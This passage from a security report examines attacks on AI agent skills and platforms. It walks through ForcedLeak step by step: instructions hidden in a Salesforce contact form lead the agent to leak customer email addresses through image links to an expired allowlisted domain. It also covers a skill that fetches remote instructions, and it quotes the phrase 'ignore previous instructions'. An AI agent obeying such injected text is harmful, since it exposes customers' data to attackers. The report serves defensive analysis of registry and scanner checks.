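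An attacker can also change what a skill does without releasing an update. In June 2026 the security company AIR published a harmless skill that directed agents to a web page for further instructions. Every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe. AIR then changed the web page. According to *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026), AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, but collected only users' email addresses.

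*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) attributes the failure to the time between review and use. Pinning the skill would not have helped, because its own files never changed. A registry could refuse skills that fetch outside instructions, but this would probably also block legitimate skills that link to online documentation. The figure of 26,000 comes from AIR, which sells security products.

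### An expired address on Salesforce's trusted list

A list of permitted web addresses can limit the damage from a prompt injection, because an agent that obeys an attacker may still be unable to send the attacker data. Salesforce, which makes software for managing customer records, had such a list for Agentforce, its platform for building AI agents. The user's browser could load images only from domains on the list. This restriction matters because an image's address can carry data. If a browser requests an image from example.com/c.png?n=ana@bank.example, the owner of example.com learns Ana's email address.

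In July 2025 researchers at the security company Noma found a way around the list, which they describe in *ForcedLeak* (2025):

1. An attacker fills in a company's public contact form and puts instructions for the agent in the description field, which accepts up to 42,000 characters.
2. An employee asks the agent to answer the enquiry.
3. The agent looks up the email addresses of other potential customers and adds them to the address of an image at my-salesforce-cms.com.
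4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends the email addresses to whoever owns that domain.

Salesforce had put my-salesforce-cms.com on its allowlist, but the domain's registration had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. The browser allowed the request because the domain was still on the list. The person or company behind an identity on an allowlist can change while the entry stays the same. In 2004, Wong, the creator of SPF, foresaw the same problem with email domains.

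Noma reported the flaw on 28 July. Salesforce regained control of the domain and, on 8 September, began enforcing a stricter list of allowed domains for its agents. Administrators must now list every outside domain their agents need, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. Each company therefore controls its own list, but someone still has to notice if a supplier lets a listed domain expire.

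The old list also allowed images from any address ending in amazonaws.com, where anyone can rent space from Amazon, so an attacker might not have needed the expired domain. PromptArmor, a security company, advises Salesforce customers to avoid such broad entries for sites that host other people's content.

Some platforms also check where an agent got a link. Glean, which makes AI software for workplaces, can remove links from an agent's answer unless they came from an accepted source, such as a trusted tool or the user's own message. But it also accepts any link to a domain the customer has marked as trusted, so the expired Salesforce domain would have passed.

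### What current checks would have caught

Registries and platforms in late 2026 use different combinations of checks. Anthropic has scanned Claude add-ons for malicious code since August, but only for customers on its Enterprise plan, which requires at least 20 users. It tells everyone else to read the code themselves, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026).

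OpenClaw now checks that a downloaded plugin matches the hash in ClawHub's records and saves the hash for later updates. Earlier versions could install plugins without this check, according to OSV, a database of software vulnerabilities. Digital signatures for skills were still a proposal at ClawHub in May, and OpenClaw's November guide to its audits does not mention them.

The table gives a rough judgement of how each check would have done in these cases.

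| Check | ClawHavoc skills | postmark-mcp | AIR's skill | Expired Salesforce domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher identity | Might have slowed mass publishing | Yes, if the publisher had to prove a link to Postmark | Probably not | Yes, if someone checked the owner again after the domain expired |
| Digital signature | No, attackers could sign their own skills | No, the developer could have signed version 1.0.16 | No | No |
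| Pinned version | No, they were harmful from the start | Yes, for users who stayed on version 1.0.15 | No | Not applicable |
| Automated scan | Some, especially those with recognisable malware links | Yes, Koi's software flagged the change | No | Not by checking the domain, but a detector might have flagged the text in the form |

Most of the evidence on scanning is about how many skills a scanner flags, with much less about how many attacks it stops. In a small test, Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, ran SkillSpector on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files that the company Workloft used or considered. They reviewed 276 findings that the scanner rated high or critical, and found that none was malicious and 269 were false positives. Some of the false positives came from skills that quoted the phrase "ignore previous instructions"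 to warn agents against it.

The scanner also blocked 9 of 10 malicious skills that the testers wrote themselves. Real attackers could test their skills against SkillSpector first, since it is free to download. The testers turned off its optional language model, which might have changed both results.

There is even less evidence about publisher checks. OpenClaw has released scan results for tens of thousands of skills, but apparently no figures on whether verified publishers upload less malware or whether its naming rules have reduced impersonation. To measure these effects, a registry would need to record which checks each publisher passed and have people review a random sample of skills, including ones no scanner flagged.
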